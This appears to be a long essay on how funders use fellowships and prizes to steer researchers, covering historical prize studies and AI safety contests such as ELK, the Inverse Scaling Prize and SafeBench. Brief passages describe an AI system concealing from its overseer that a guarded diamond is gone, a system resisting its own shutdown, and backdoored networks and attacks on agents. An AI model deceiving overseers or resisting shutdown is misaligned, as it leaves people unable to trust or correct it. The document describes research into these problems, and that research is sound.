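A student who published on four topics during her doctorate and later returned to three of them would score 0.75. The measure is easy to calculate from publication records, but a funder should be careful with it because it ignores how much a graduate works on each topic. One later paper on an old topic counts as much as ten, and adding twenty new topics doesn't change the score. Somebody who now gives 5% of her time to the funder's problem could score 1. The share of a graduate's later papers that address the problem would be more informative.

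*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) compares the topics of mentees with those of their mentors. Mentees' work overall was spread fairly evenly over the mentor's main topics, the mentor's secondary topics and new topics. Those who surpassed their mentors did so mainly through secondary and new topics, and impact was highest at a moderate distance from the mentor's work. So a funder who places students with an expert on its problem should expect a good deal of drift from the expert's main topics, particularly among the best students. Some of this drift is welcome, since a neglected problem may need people who approach it differently from their teachers.

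Students seem to pick up research habits as well as topics from their advisers. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) finds that scientists tend to resemble their main adviser in how widely they work across fields. The resemblance is weaker for an adviser's later students and when the gap in career age between adviser and student is wider. This could mean that younger advisers influence their students more, perhaps because they spend more time at the bench with them. But students also choose their advisers, and those who like to work across fields may look for an adviser who does too.

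### Whether students are free to move

One objection to steering research through students is that many depend on a supervisor's grant, which already has a topic. Freeman and colleagues cite figures showing that in 2001 only 13% of full-time graduate students in the United States named a fellowship or traineeship as their main source of support. Many of the others could have changed topic only with permission from someone who had good reasons to refuse.

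A personal fellowship makes a student less dependent on her supervisor. She can take an NSF fellowship to another university, so she can leave a supervisor who won't support the work she wants to do. She also costs her next supervisor less, so he can more easily agree to an unfamiliar topic. The NIH programme gave its trainees some of the same freedom within the institution. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who taught there, thought it important that they choose their own problems and not act as "servants" in their supervisors' research.

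A student with her own money still needs somebody to teach her, and sometimes a laboratory. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (Raptis, Gasque and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem among postdoctoral fellowships in space physics. Before applying to NASA's programme, applicants have to find an adviser at NASA or an affiliated site and develop their proposal together. The adviser can therefore shape the topic before the fellow receives any money. NSF's equivalent offers a wider choice of hosts but still requires a mentor. Raptis and colleagues conclude that salary support alone does not guarantee the chance to lead research. They also cite near-miss studies in which early grants affected later careers.

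Too little supervision is also a problem. BRISPO's *New article on how PhD candidates experience autonomy in their doctoral trajectory* summarises a 2025 focus-group study by Glorieux, Spruyt and van Tienoven. The doctoral candidates valued their independence but often struggled with unclear expectations and limited support. A student who takes up a neglected problem is especially at risk, because her department may have nobody who knows the subject.

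The reply to the objection therefore holds for fellowships that come with a suitable supervisor, or with help finding one. *Choosing to succeed* (Pavliuk and Zhuchkova, 2025) recommends matchmaking systems and student mentoring for doctoral students choosing a supervisor, especially where they have few options. A funder could provide this quite cheaply by keeping a list of supervisors willing to take students on the problem it funds. Without such help, fellowships are likely to go to the students who least need redirecting, those whose supervisors already work on the problem.

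### Three pools of applicants

Career stage is only a rough guide to whether an award will change what an applicant works on. A more useful question is whether she has no topic yet, works in an adjacent field, or is already committed to the problem.

Students without a topic have little to give up and have to work on something, so an award has a good chance of determining what they work on. But they are hard to reach. Myers found that most people who answer a targeted call already work close to its subject, and a student who has never thought about human oversight of AI will probably not read a call for proposals on it. The funder may have to find these students through courses or visits to departments. They will also take a long time to become useful. Even the doctors at NIH, who arrived with medical degrees, needed two or three years of training.

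Researchers in an adjacent field can contribute within months. For example, a statistician who studies errors in medical tests could apply much of what she knows to testing AI systems. An award is most likely to change her work if she already wants to switch and her current grant won't pay for it. Otherwise, she may return to her old topic when the money runs out. Researchers in this group can also relabel their existing work most easily, because it is close enough to the funder's problem that a new introduction can make it fit the description.

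People already committed to the problem can contribute immediately, but most of them would have carried on without the award. The exceptions are people about to leave, and in some fields there may be many. In a 2025 survey that Raptis and colleagues describe, more than half of the North American respondents, all early-career space physicists, wanted to stay in the field but feared that a lack of funding could force them out. Some of them may stay anyway. To better identify applicants who would otherwise leave, a funder can ask when their contracts end and what other offers they have. These questions matter a good deal for a programme like BlueDot's, which favours people who are already moving into the field.

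Which group offers the best value for money depends on how long the funder can wait. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a foundation gives ten awards to each group. The useful years gained equal the number of people whose path the award changes multiplied by the years each spends on the problem after learning enough to contribute.

| | Students without a topic | Researchers in an adjacent field | People already committed |
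|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the award changes their path | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Time before they are useful | 2 years | 6 months | None |
| Years on the problem that the award adds | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Useful years gained within 3 years | 4 | 6.25 | 3 |
| Useful years gained within 10 years | 24 | 8.75 | 6 |

If the problem needs results within three years, adjacent researchers are the better choice. Over ten years, awards to students yield nearly three times as many useful years of work. But this depends almost entirely on the assumption that a redirected student stays for eight years. If she leaves after three, two of them spent learning, ten awards to students yield only 4 useful years over the decade, fewer than ten awards to either of the other groups.

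## Using a prize: whom contests attract and what they leave behind

A funder that awards fellowships has to guess which applicants the money would change. The sponsor of an inducement prize does not have to guess, because it publishes a goal and pays whoever reaches it. Challenge Works (2026), which runs such contests, argues that prizes lower barriers to entry because they specify the goal and leave the method open. An unknown student can win without persuading a panel that she is promising, but she has to pay for the work herself, and the sponsor has to be able to tell whether she has succeeded.

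### What entrants earn

Suppose a foundation offers $50,000 for the best solution to a problem, and 200 people spend 40 hours each on their entries. Together they work 8,000 hours, so the prize pays an average of $6.25 an hour. The winner earns $1,250 an hour, and the other 199 earn nothing.

Someone deciding whether to enter faces a simple inequality:

pA + b > wh

Here p is the entrant's chance of winning, A is the purse, h is the hours the entry takes, and w is what an hour is worth to her. Everything else she gets from entering, such as practice, a publishable result or the attention of an employer, is b. With a one-in-200 chance, pA is $250. If she values her time at $25 an hour, the entry costs her $1,000, so she needs $750 worth of other benefits. Without them, she would have to believe that her chance is at least 2%. All 200 entrants may believe this, but they can't all be right,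 since 200 chances of 2% would require four winners.

A larger prize may not raise entrants' average pay. If a $50,000 prize attracts 200 people who each work 40 hours, they earn an average of $6.25 an hour. If a $100,000 prize attracts 400 such people, the average is the same. The foundation may still be pleased with the $50,000 prize, since it draws 8,000 hours of work and grants at $25 an hour would have bought only 2,000. But much of that time may go into 200 people trying the same three ideas.

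People with a salary or a stipend can fit 40 hours of work into a few weeks of evenings. A problem that takes six months is harder to take on because the money comes only at the end. A graduate between jobs may have the best idea and still have to take other work. So a contest that is formally open to everyone favours people with savings, spare time or an employer who doesn't mind, along with people who overrate their chances. The sponsor can reduce this bias by paying for promising outlines before the full entries are due, or by splitting the purse. With twenty prizes of $2,500, the average pay is unchanged and one entrant in ten gets something, but the best entry earns much less.

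The same arithmetic limits how well a prize can steer research. The first-year student in the switching example needed $20,000 to change his topic. A $50,000 prize would be worth that much to him only if he had at least a 40% chance of winning. A contest can far more easily get him to spend a few weeks on a problem than to change his topic. If he stays with the problem afterwards, it will probably be because those weeks showed him that he liked it or was good at it.

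### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The most detailed statistical evidence on inducement prizes comes from English agriculture. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied the annual shows of the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939, where 15,032 inventions competed and the judges made 1,986 awards. The Society announced most prizes a year ahead and tested the machines, often on working farms. In 1877 it offered a gold medal for a machine that bound sheaves of corn, but withheld it because the judges decided that no entry worked well enough. The American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick won the medal the next year with an improved machine.

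From 1856 to 1872, the Society followed a three-year rotation set in 1855. It offered prizes for tillage and drainage in one year, for growing and harvesting crops in the next, and for preparing crops and cattle feed in the third. If it had instead offered prizes for whatever inventors were already improving quickly, entries and patents would have risen along with the prizes even if the prizes did nothing. Under the rotation, a natural surge of interest in ploughs could produce the same pattern only if it returned every three years in step with the timetable. Brunt and colleagues compared each category of machine with itself over time, allowing for the category's own trend and for changes that affected all categories in a given year.

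Prizes attracted entrants. Over the whole century, doubling the cash offered in a category was associated with about 7% more entrants, and each additional medal with about 12% more. In the rotation years, a gold medal was associated with 144% more entrants. The size of that effect is quite uncertain because the Society often offered cash alongside its gold medals. Most of the effect disappears in one analysis that accounts for the cash, but it remains in another.

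The evidence on patents is weaker. Brunt and colleagues found no detectable effect over the full century. In the rotation years, each additional medal was associated with 8% more patents in its category in the year of the show, a gold medal with 12% to 16% more, and a doubling of the cash with less than 1% more. Brunt and colleagues reasonably consider the rotation years the most reliable. But if the Society had been chasing popular categories in other years, the estimates for those years should have been too high, and they were lower than those for the rotation years.

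Brunt and colleagues suggest that the rotation made the prizes more effective by giving inventors longer notice. They also concede that inventors who knew the timetable may have held their work back until their category's turn came. In that case, the prize would have delayed some of the inventions behind the extra patents. The gold-medal estimates also depend on very few cases, since the Society announced only 16 gold medals in the years studied.

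Some winners probably entered machines they already had. Of the patented entries, only 16% of those that won had a patent application from the year of the show, compared with 29% of those that lost. A modern sponsor has the same problem when a researcher enters a paper she would have written anyway.

### Why medals did more than cash

The cash prizes were small compared with the cost of the work. They averaged about a third of the price of one winning machine, and in 1848 the makers complained that even a win did not cover their expenses and lost time. But a medal helped to sell the machine. A typical show drew about 100,000 visitors, and the winner could keep advertising the Society's approval after the show closed.

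The cash prizes seem to have worked partly in the same way. Brunt and colleagues separated the number of cash prizes from their average size and found that doubling the number went with 23% more entrants, while larger prizes went with slightly fewer. Manufacturers apparently wanted to be able to say that they had won something, so most of the reward was in the b term of the entry inequality.

A new foundation cannot get this result just by awarding medals. Farmers trusted the Society's approval because it tested the machines hard. Its engineer invented an instrument to measure the force each plough needed, and in 1871 the Society sent traction engines around a course of nearly two miles over rough ground. An 1878 estimate put the cost of the trials at £2,000 a year, while the cash prizes averaged under £150 a show in 1871 prices. A funder who spends the whole budget on prize money and leaves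 the judging to a few busy volunteers may be underfunding the work that gives the prize its value.

### Whether the prizes redirected anyone

Brunt and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that prizes had only redirected inventors' work. If an inventor drops a threshing machine to compete for a plough prize, England gains a plough but loses a threshing machine, so the prize has not increased invention overall. A funder trying to steer research would consider that redirection a success.

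Of the 705 people who entered between 1856 and 1872, 454 entered more than once, and 95 of those changed category. Brunt and colleagues tested whether a given inventor was more likely to change category when other categories offered prizes. Neither medals nor cash raised the odds by a statistically significant amount, and in one version of the test, more cash was associated with less switching.

Abstracts of the paper differ on whether redirection explains the rise in innovation. In the 2011 draft, redirection "cannot" explain it, and a blog post, *Economics of Innovation* (2012), quotes the same conclusion from the journal version. In a bibliography's abstract for Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas's *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), redirection explains part of the rise. The draft's tests fit the first wording better, because they detected no redirection. But "we found no sign of it" would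 be safer than "cannot", because the estimates for prestigious medals leaned toward more switching, though their margins of error included no effect.

This result is rather discouraging for steering, because the prizes may have led inventors to do more in the category they already worked in without moving many of them to a new one. But the test covers only people who entered or patented repeatedly, so it misses, for example, a clockmaker who had never worked on farm machinery before building one reaper for one show.

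The prizes also seem to have influenced people who never competed. In the rotation years, medals were associated with a similar increase in patents among agricultural inventors who did not enter the shows. Brunt and colleagues think these inventors learned from the prize list which improvements farmers wanted. If so, a sponsor can influence some researchers just by credibly announcing that a problem matters.

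### When the best inventors stay away

The record of the Royal Society of Arts, founded in London in 1754, is much less encouraging. The society published an annual list of inventions and activities it wished to reward. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, found that it offered nearly 6,000 premiums between 1754 and 1782 and paid only about a third of them. Its committees often chose goals badly. They offered premiums for spinning wheels in 1795, decades after mechanised spinning had arrived. From 1782 to 1819 they offered a gold medal for a cheap, portable version of an astronomical instrument from 1690, but nobody claimed it.

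The payments also drifted away from the Society's stated priorities, which a count of winners would not have shown. Projects in the British colonies made up 37% of the value it offered but only 10% of what it paid. The "polite arts", mainly drawing, painting and sculpture, made up 12% of the offers and 55% of the payments. The Society offered several hundred pounds for growing hemp in the American colonies and got no applicants, whereas London presumably already had plenty of people who could draw.

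Khan's main explanation is adverse selection, meaning that the terms of the prize put off the people with the most to contribute. For almost half its history the Society refused to reward patented inventions, on the principle that useful information should circulate freely, as a review of its history in The Spectator Australia explains. Inventors with something valuable therefore took out a patent and ignored the Society. John Morris, a carpenter from Greenwich, gave up an award of twenty guineas to patent his window shutters. In Khan's sample of about 2,500 awards, only 15% were for things that could have been patented.

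She also found that medals tended to go to fields that produced fewer patents through 1890. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a society that excludes patented inventions will naturally reward fields in which people don't patent. It is more telling that most recognised inventors of the Industrial Revolution are missing from the list of winners, and that the Society eventually gave up on prizes and campaigned for better patent laws.

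Khan objects to the study of the Agricultural Society because its entrants could hold a patent and win a prize for the same machine, so they never had to choose. She is right about the rules, but this difference also explains much of the disagreement between the two histories. The Agricultural Society's prizes added to what a good inventor could earn elsewhere, while the Society of Arts asked inventors to give up those earnings. Researchers are usually rewarded with publication and credit, so a sponsor who demands secrecy, takes ownership of the results or wants entries in a form no journal would accept is likely to attract people who had little to publish.

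Sponsors also like to cite famous successes, which Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, treats as poor guides. The best known is the longitude prize of 1714, in which the British government offered up to £20,000 for a way to determine a ship's position at sea. John Harrison solved the problem with a clock in the 1750s, after decades of work. According to Brunt and colleagues, he then waited until 1773 for partial payment, after a bitter dispute over whether he had met the conditions. The dispute lasted years even though the goal had looked easy to check.

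### Outsiders and posted problems

Modern prizes can attract a lot of work from people who can afford to compete. Brunt and colleagues cite the $10 million X Prize for private spaceflight. Twenty-six teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it, or nearly $4 million each on average, for an average expected return of under $400,000 in prize money. Publicity, future business and the pleasure of building a spaceship must have made up much of the difference.

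*Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), by Fiona Murray and co-authors, compares economic theory with a later contest, the Progressive Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for highly efficient cars. Murray and her co-authors observed the contest, interviewed people and surveyed participants. Theorists tend to assume that a sponsor can state the goal and choose a sum that makes the effort worthwhile. The study found that writing the specification was far more complicated than this. A sponsor who wants "an efficient car", for example, has to decide how to compare an electric car with a petrol one. The study also found that the prize money was only one of several incentives, and that theorists had largely overlooked the work of running the contest.

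Smaller contests have attracted useful outsiders. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied scientific problems that were posted online for anyone to try after company laboratories had failed to solve them. Reviewers judged the solutions without knowing who had sent them. Solvers were more likely to win when the problem lay further from their own field. Women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani regarded as further from the scientific establishment, did better than men.

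Outsiders can do well in contests despite the pivot penalty, the finding by Hill and colleagues that papers do worse the further their authors have moved from their earlier work. A scientist who moves into a new field has to learn which questions matter there and convince its reviewers, whereas a solver on a contest website is given the question and may recognise it as something her own field solved years ago. She also chooses which problems to attempt, so the winning outsiders were people who thought they had an answer, and a randomly chosen outsider would presumably do worse. After sending in her solution, she can go back to her usual work, so the sponsor's field may be no larger after the contest.

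None of these studies compares the later research topics of contest entrants with those of similar people who did not enter. Challenge Works acknowledges that there is still little evidence on what prizes add, partly because sponsors tailor each prize to a particular problem, which makes prizes hard to compare. The case for using contests to find solutions is therefore much stronger than the case for using them to change careers.

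### What happens to a topic after a recognition prize

A recognition prize may draw others to the winner's subject. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, looked for this effect in 405 prizes awarded between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, for a total of 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines.

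They matched each of these with five other topics from the same discipline. To qualify, the matches had to have grown at about the same rate in every one of the ten years before the prize, on six measures that included papers, citations and new entrants. After the prize, Jin and colleagues tracked the gap

Δₜ = log(Yₜ) − log(Ỹₜ)

where Yₜ is, for example, the number of papers on the prizewinning topic in year t, and Ỹₜ is the average for its five matches. The percentage gap is e raised to the power Δₜ, minus one. After ten years Δ for papers was 0.335, so the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than their matches. They also had 37% more new entrants, and nearly half of the entrants were publishing their first paper. These are the early-career researchers a funder would most like to attract.

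Committees may have picked topics that were about to grow. The matching accounts for topics that were already growing fast, since their matches had grown equally fast, but not for a committee of experts who notice that a new method has just made a slow subject exciting. Two of the results fit this explanation well. The gap opened in the first year after the prize, when many of the new papers must have come from projects started before it. Growth was also greater when the winner had begun working on the topic recently, as one would expect if committees were spotting subjects that were starting to grow.

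Jin and colleagues rightly describe their test as non-causal. They checked one rival explanation, that grants caused the growth. In a subset of 2,853 topics with NIH funding, the level of funding stayed flat after the prize while the topics still grew. That makes NIH money an unlikely cause, but it doesn't show what the committees knew.

Growth also varied widely around the average. About 60% of the prizewinning topics grew more than their matches, compared with the half or so expected if prizes made no difference. Some of the weakness may come from how Jin and colleagues assigned topics, since a chemist with ten papers on each of four subjects may have won the prize for only one of them. Even so, a sponsor should not count on a prize to produce 40% growth in its own field.

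Prizes with cash were associated with only about 2% more citation growth than those without, after adjustment for other features of the prize. Prizes limited to one discipline were associated with about 5% more. As at the agricultural shows, prestige seems to have mattered more than cash. The sample consists of prizes well known enough to have a Wikipedia entry, such as the Turing Award in computing, so a new $10,000 award that few people in the field have heard of would probably have less effect.

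### What happens to the winner

Even if a prize draws others into a field, it may encourage the winner to leave it. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) compared Fields Medal winners with other outstanding mathematicians who had not won. The comparison is fairly convincing, because the medal's four-year cycle and age limit exclude some equally good mathematicians for reasons unrelated to their work. Oded Schramm, for example, was born three weeks too early to be eligible in 2002, and a younger collaborator of his won at the next award, in 2006.

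Borjas and Doran compared Fields medallists with contenders for the medal, whom they identified from the winners of six other major prizes. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. After it, the medallists published fewer papers, received fewer citations and supervised fewer students than the contenders. They also moved more often between the 73 fields the American Mathematical Society uses to classify papers, and sometimes out of pure mathematics. René Thom, who won for work in topology, became better known for the catastrophe theory he developed later, as The Week's *How winning awards can drag down productivity* recounts.

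About half of the fall in output came from this movement into unfamiliar fields, where a paper takes longer to write. Borjas and Doran explain the fall as an effect of wealth. A medallist's position is secure, so she can work on whatever interests her, or work less. Their estimate of the fall may be somewhat too large. Two of the prizes they used to find contenders, the Abel and the Wolf, usually go to mathematicians late in their careers, so the comparison group may contain too many people who stayed productive.

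The drift is not necessarily a loss to science, since a great mathematician may do more good in a new field than by writing another paper in the old one, but it is a loss to a sponsor who gave the prize to keep her on its problem. Early-career researchers may react differently, because a modest award gives them much less security than a medallist has. NBER's *Prizes and Productivity*, a summary of the research, includes the economists' own caution that other prizes may have different effects. A student who wins $5,000 for a thesis on a neglected problem still needs a job, and the prize may help her get one in that field but could equally help her get one in another.

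### When a small prize suits a research problem

A foundation with $50,000 to spend on human oversight of AI systems might consider two questions. The first is whether someone can write a program that finds errors human reviewers miss in a set of computer code. The foundation could score such programs on examples it has kept hidden. The second is how people should supervise a system that knows more than they do.

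The first question suits a prize quite well. Entries are easy to score, and a losing entrant can see that she lost fairly. A competent programmer can attempt it in a few weeks without giving up her job. The foundation doesn't know who is likely to solve it, and someone who has spent years looking for faults in aircraft software might do better than anyone in the field. If the foundation could name the three people most likely to succeed, it would do better to pay them directly. The foundation should also let entrants publish and keep their code, so that the prize adds to what they would earn anyway. It should ask what each entrant had done before the announcement, since some will submit programs they had already finished.

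The second question suits a fellowship or a small grant better, because nobody can specify in advance what would count as an answer. In an essay contest, entrants would try to guess what the judges like. If the foundation expects to recognise good work when it sees it, it could promise an annual prize for recent papers on the subject. Researchers would have to believe that the prize will still exist when they finish their papers, so five annual prizes of $10,000, with the money set aside at the start, would probably influence more of them than a single prize of $50,000.

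For a funder that wants people to stay with the problem, the most valuable result of the first contest may be its list of entrants. It identifies people who can do the work, including some with no publications or contacts in the field, whom a fellowship panel would probably have passed over. The foundation could offer a $20,000 prize and use the other $30,000 to pay three of the strongest newcomers $10,000 each for a few months of further work. The smaller prize would put off some entrants, but the newcomers could keep working without relying on savings, and the foundation would find out whether any of them wanted to continue.

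## Prizes in AI safety and what they produced

Since 2017, AI safety organisations have held contests ranging from tasks a computer can score to questions where nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like. Several organisers also hoped to find new researchers, so the contests are a fairly direct test of whether prizes can bring people into a field. Unfortunately, the organisers kept much better records of the entries than of the people who sent them.

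### An open call for ideas

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev started the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017 with money from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They asked for technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment that entrants had recently published. Because the call was so broad, the judges had to compare proofs about learning algorithms with essays on how an AI system might deflect threats, and they relied mostly on their own taste.

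In *Announcement* (2018), Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported over 40 entries to the prize's first round. They tripled the planned purse to $15,000 and divided it among six winners. The second round drew 37 entries, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave five winners another $15,000. Only 12 people entered the third round, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) paid two winners $10,000. The fourth round drew 10 entries. In *Announcement* (2019), Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave four awards worth $20,000 and ended the prize, citing the fall in participation.

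The fall may have been smaller than it looks. The organisers counted entries in the first two rounds and participants in the third, and in the fourth they allowed only one entry per participant. Still, a growing reputation did not bring in more people each time.

Most of the early money went to people who were already doing research. Eight of the eleven awards in the first two rounds went to researchers at universities or research institutes. One reader objected that the top award in the second round had gone to a 67-page paper that was in progress before the round began. Christiano replied that he wanted good alignment work to be well funded whether or not the prize had caused it. He also worried that if the judges rewarded only work the prize had caused, every winner would have to make it look as though the prize had made a difference. His worry is sound, and it applies equally to grant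 programmes that ask applicants what the money would change.

### A contest judged by counterexample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, held a contest in early 2022 on "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. For example, an AI system might guard a diamond and predict what a security camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the system may work out that the diamond is gone, while a person watching the video thinks the diamond is safe. ARC wanted a way to train the system to report what it knows rather than what the person would believe.

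Proposals are hard to test because both kinds of system give the same answers in every case that people can check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore judged them by argument. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the counterexamples that had defeated every approach so far, and ARC promised at least $5,000 for any proposal that survived them all. A proposal could win $50,000 if it was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. The list let entrants check their proposals before submitting them, which is unusual for a question this abstract.

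The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) prize, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the maximum prize of $50,000. ARC found some new ideas and counterexamples among the entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and it said it had underestimated how much the entries would overlap. It sorted about 90% of the proposals into a few families and described a counterexample to each family.

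This would be a poor return on $274,000 if ARC had only wanted a solution, but it had said beforehand that a major purpose of the prizes was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. It had also said it would reward ideas it had already considered. A newcomer who independently arrives at an idea ARC has already tried has shown that she can do this kind of research.

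### Tasks that larger models do worse

Language models usually get better at a task as they grow. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, offered awards for finding important tasks on which they get worse. One winning task was to write a quotation ending in the word "heavy", given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Small models sometimes did this, while larger ones were more likely to complete the original proverb.

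The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize could do much of the scoring by computer. Each entrant submitted at least 300 examples with correct answers, and the organisers ran them on models of different sizes. They included private models from Anthropic and DeepMind so that an entrant could not win by finding the quirks of one public model. But they also had to judge whether each task mattered. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* listed $250,000 in prizes, including a $100,000 grand prize. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, reported 99 submissions over two rounds and eleven third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers awarded no second or grand prize because, for many of the tasks, entrants had not shown convincingly enough that the failures would matter in the real world.

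The contest therefore paid out only 22% of its prize money, but it produced material that other researchers could use. McKenzie and colleagues released the winning datasets and proposed four explanations for the failures, such as a tendency to repeat memorised text instead of following instructions. Google researchers then tried the tasks on a larger model and found that performance improved again on seven of the eleven. This undermined the idea that performance would keep getting worse as models grew, and the researchers could test it quickly because the datasets were already available.

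### Essays on questions without a test

The AI Alignment Awards, announced in late 2022, ran two contests. One was about goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a system trained on game levels where a coin is always at the right-hand end may learn to run right, and then run past the coin when it is placed elsewhere. The other was about the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable system that doesn't try to prevent or cause its own shutdown.

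Entrants could submit up to 500 words, plus attachments. No one could test most of the proposals on a powerful AI system, so the judges assessed how well entrants understood the problem, explained their ideas and recognised the limitations. In the discussion of *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* (2022), Sam Bowman, who was helping run the Inverse Scaling Prize, warned that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. The organisers replied that they were mainly looking for newcomers, and that nobody had yet defined the core problems of alignment well enough to set precise criteria.

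*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) lists seven final prizes totalling $61,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000 each, from 118 submissions. The organisers had advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but expected most to be under $20,000, and the largest award was $16,000. Elliott Thornley won it for two theorems on why the shutdown problem is hard and a proposal for training AI systems to have no preference about when they are shut down. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 although one of the judges, John Wentworth, thought the proposal was not particularly promising. Wentworth was impressed by how well Ruthenis understood the problem, so the prize seems to have been awarded more for Ruthenis's promise as a researcher than for the proposal.

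Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, by contrast, sought arguments that might change its own views on how soon AI could become powerful enough to remake society and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Entries on such questions are hard to judge because the events may be decades away. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) reported 135 submissions and six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, for a total of $225,000. He admitted that other judges could reasonably have picked other winners, and asked researchers not to treat the winning entries as a guide to the most promising topics. Because the contest was designed to change the funder's views, it provides little evidence about whether prizes can change the views of the people who enter.

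### Benchmarks and hidden flaws

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, has preferred questions with clearer answers. Its *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) offered $50,000 for ways to find hidden behaviour planted in a neural network. An organiser who plants the behaviour knows which networks contain it and can count the correct answers.

The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition asked for benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI systems, in this case on safety. Judges can run a benchmark to see whether it gives clear results, but they still have to decide whether a better score would make anyone safer. The contest was open from March 2024 to February 2025, according to *$250K in Prizes*. It drew nearly 100 submissions, and eight winners shared $250,000, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* (2025).

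At least some of that money rewarded work that already had an audience. AgentDojo, which tests AI agents under attack, won one of the three $50,000 first prizes. Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich had released it in 2024 and presented it at a leading machine-learning conference before CAIS chose the winners (Invariant Labs, *AgentDojo wins competition*). Cybench, another first-prize winner, came from a Stanford team that included a law student but had computer science professors as advisers (Stanford Law School, *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*). CAIS may have encouraged both teams to polish or publicise their work, but the prize doesn't seem to have drawn them into research.

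Contests have since drawn more entries. In 2025 OpenAI held one to find safety flaws in gpt-oss, a model it had released for anyone to download. Durner, who took part, reports that there were more than 600 submissions and that fifteen teams of prizewinners and honourable mentions presented their work. Smaller sums have gone to students and hobbyists through existing events. Open Philanthropy, for example, added $20,000 in awards, split among six people, for the AI safety category of a Berkeley hackathon on AI agents (Good Ventures lists the grants). Harms announced his retroactive prizes for corrigibility research in 2026.

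### What the winners did before and afterwards

No published study appears to have tracked the entrants to any of these contests or compared them with similar people who did not enter. The careers of individual winners are therefore the best available evidence, although winners are the entrants most likely to have stayed in the field anyway.

The AI Alignment Prize changed what some of its winners wrote. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment non-profit, won in the first round. He said his winning post had sat in a drafts folder for months, about 20% complete, and that he probably would not have finished it without the prize. The prize also got him writing in public, and he won again in two later rounds. Vanessa Kosoy, also at MIRI, thought that without the prize she would have written an essay on her research agenda much later or not at all.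 Both already worked on alignment, so the prize brought forward their writing but did not change which field they worked in.

One winner in the third round was a graduate student researching computational molecule design, who worked on alignment for five to ten hours a week, on walks and in dull classes. He had developed the winning idea for his application to an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. By the time he won again in the fourth round, he was a former CHAI intern (CHAI, 2019). The prize rewarded a move into alignment that he had already started, and the internship probably did more to complete it.

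The ELK contest has better examples of newcomers. Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest award listed in *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, while a doctoral student in mathematics. He later joined Anthropic to work on alignment. Adam Jermyn, an astrophysicist who won with Nicholas Schiefer, also went on to Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, already an AI researcher at OpenAI when he won, later joined ARC. A funder would be pleased with these careers, but it is unclear how much credit ARC's contest deserves. Someone who spends their free time on a long technical report about honest AI is already interested in the subject, and may have been looking for a way into the field before hearing about the prize.

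The same people also appear across several prizes. John Maxwell won in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, Abram Demski shared an award in its last round, and both later won in the ELK contest. Ruthenis won in the ELK contest and, a year later, at the Alignment Awards, whose organisers had said they were mainly targeting people new to alignment research. Another of the Awards' seven final prizes went to a team that included Ethan Perez, an organiser of the Inverse Scaling Prize. Because Perez was an adviser to the Awards, his three teammates took the money. The repeat winners suggest that the pool of capable entrants was small, though repeat wins are not a failure if the work is good.

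Thornley's case is more encouraging. A philosopher by training, he kept working on the shutdown problem and later ran experiments with colleagues, training simple agents roughly as his entry had proposed. But he too may have planned to continue whatever the judges decided.

The Inverse Scaling Prize seems to have reached furthest into ordinary machine learning. Seven of its eleven winning tasks came from teams with at least one member at a university. Two of the winners, Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang, then wrote a paper with colleagues on why language models struggle with negation, the subject of their entry. Their entry was probably easy to develop further because it was already a dataset with a measurable result, the form machine-learning conferences expect.

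### Solutions, attempts and people

None of the contests on open theoretical problems produced a solution. Three offered a top prize of $50,000 or $100,000 that nobody won, so the sponsors paid only a modest amount for a large number of attempts.

| Contest | Entries | Total paid | Paid per entry | Largest award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize (four rounds) | About 100 | $60,000 | $600 | $7,500 |
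| ELK | 197 | $274,000 | $1,400 | $20,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | $55,000 | $560 | $5,000 |
| Alignment Awards | 118 | $66,000 | $560 | $16,000 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 135 | $225,000 | $1,700 | $50,000 |
| SafeBench | Nearly 100 | $250,000 | $2,500 | $50,000 |

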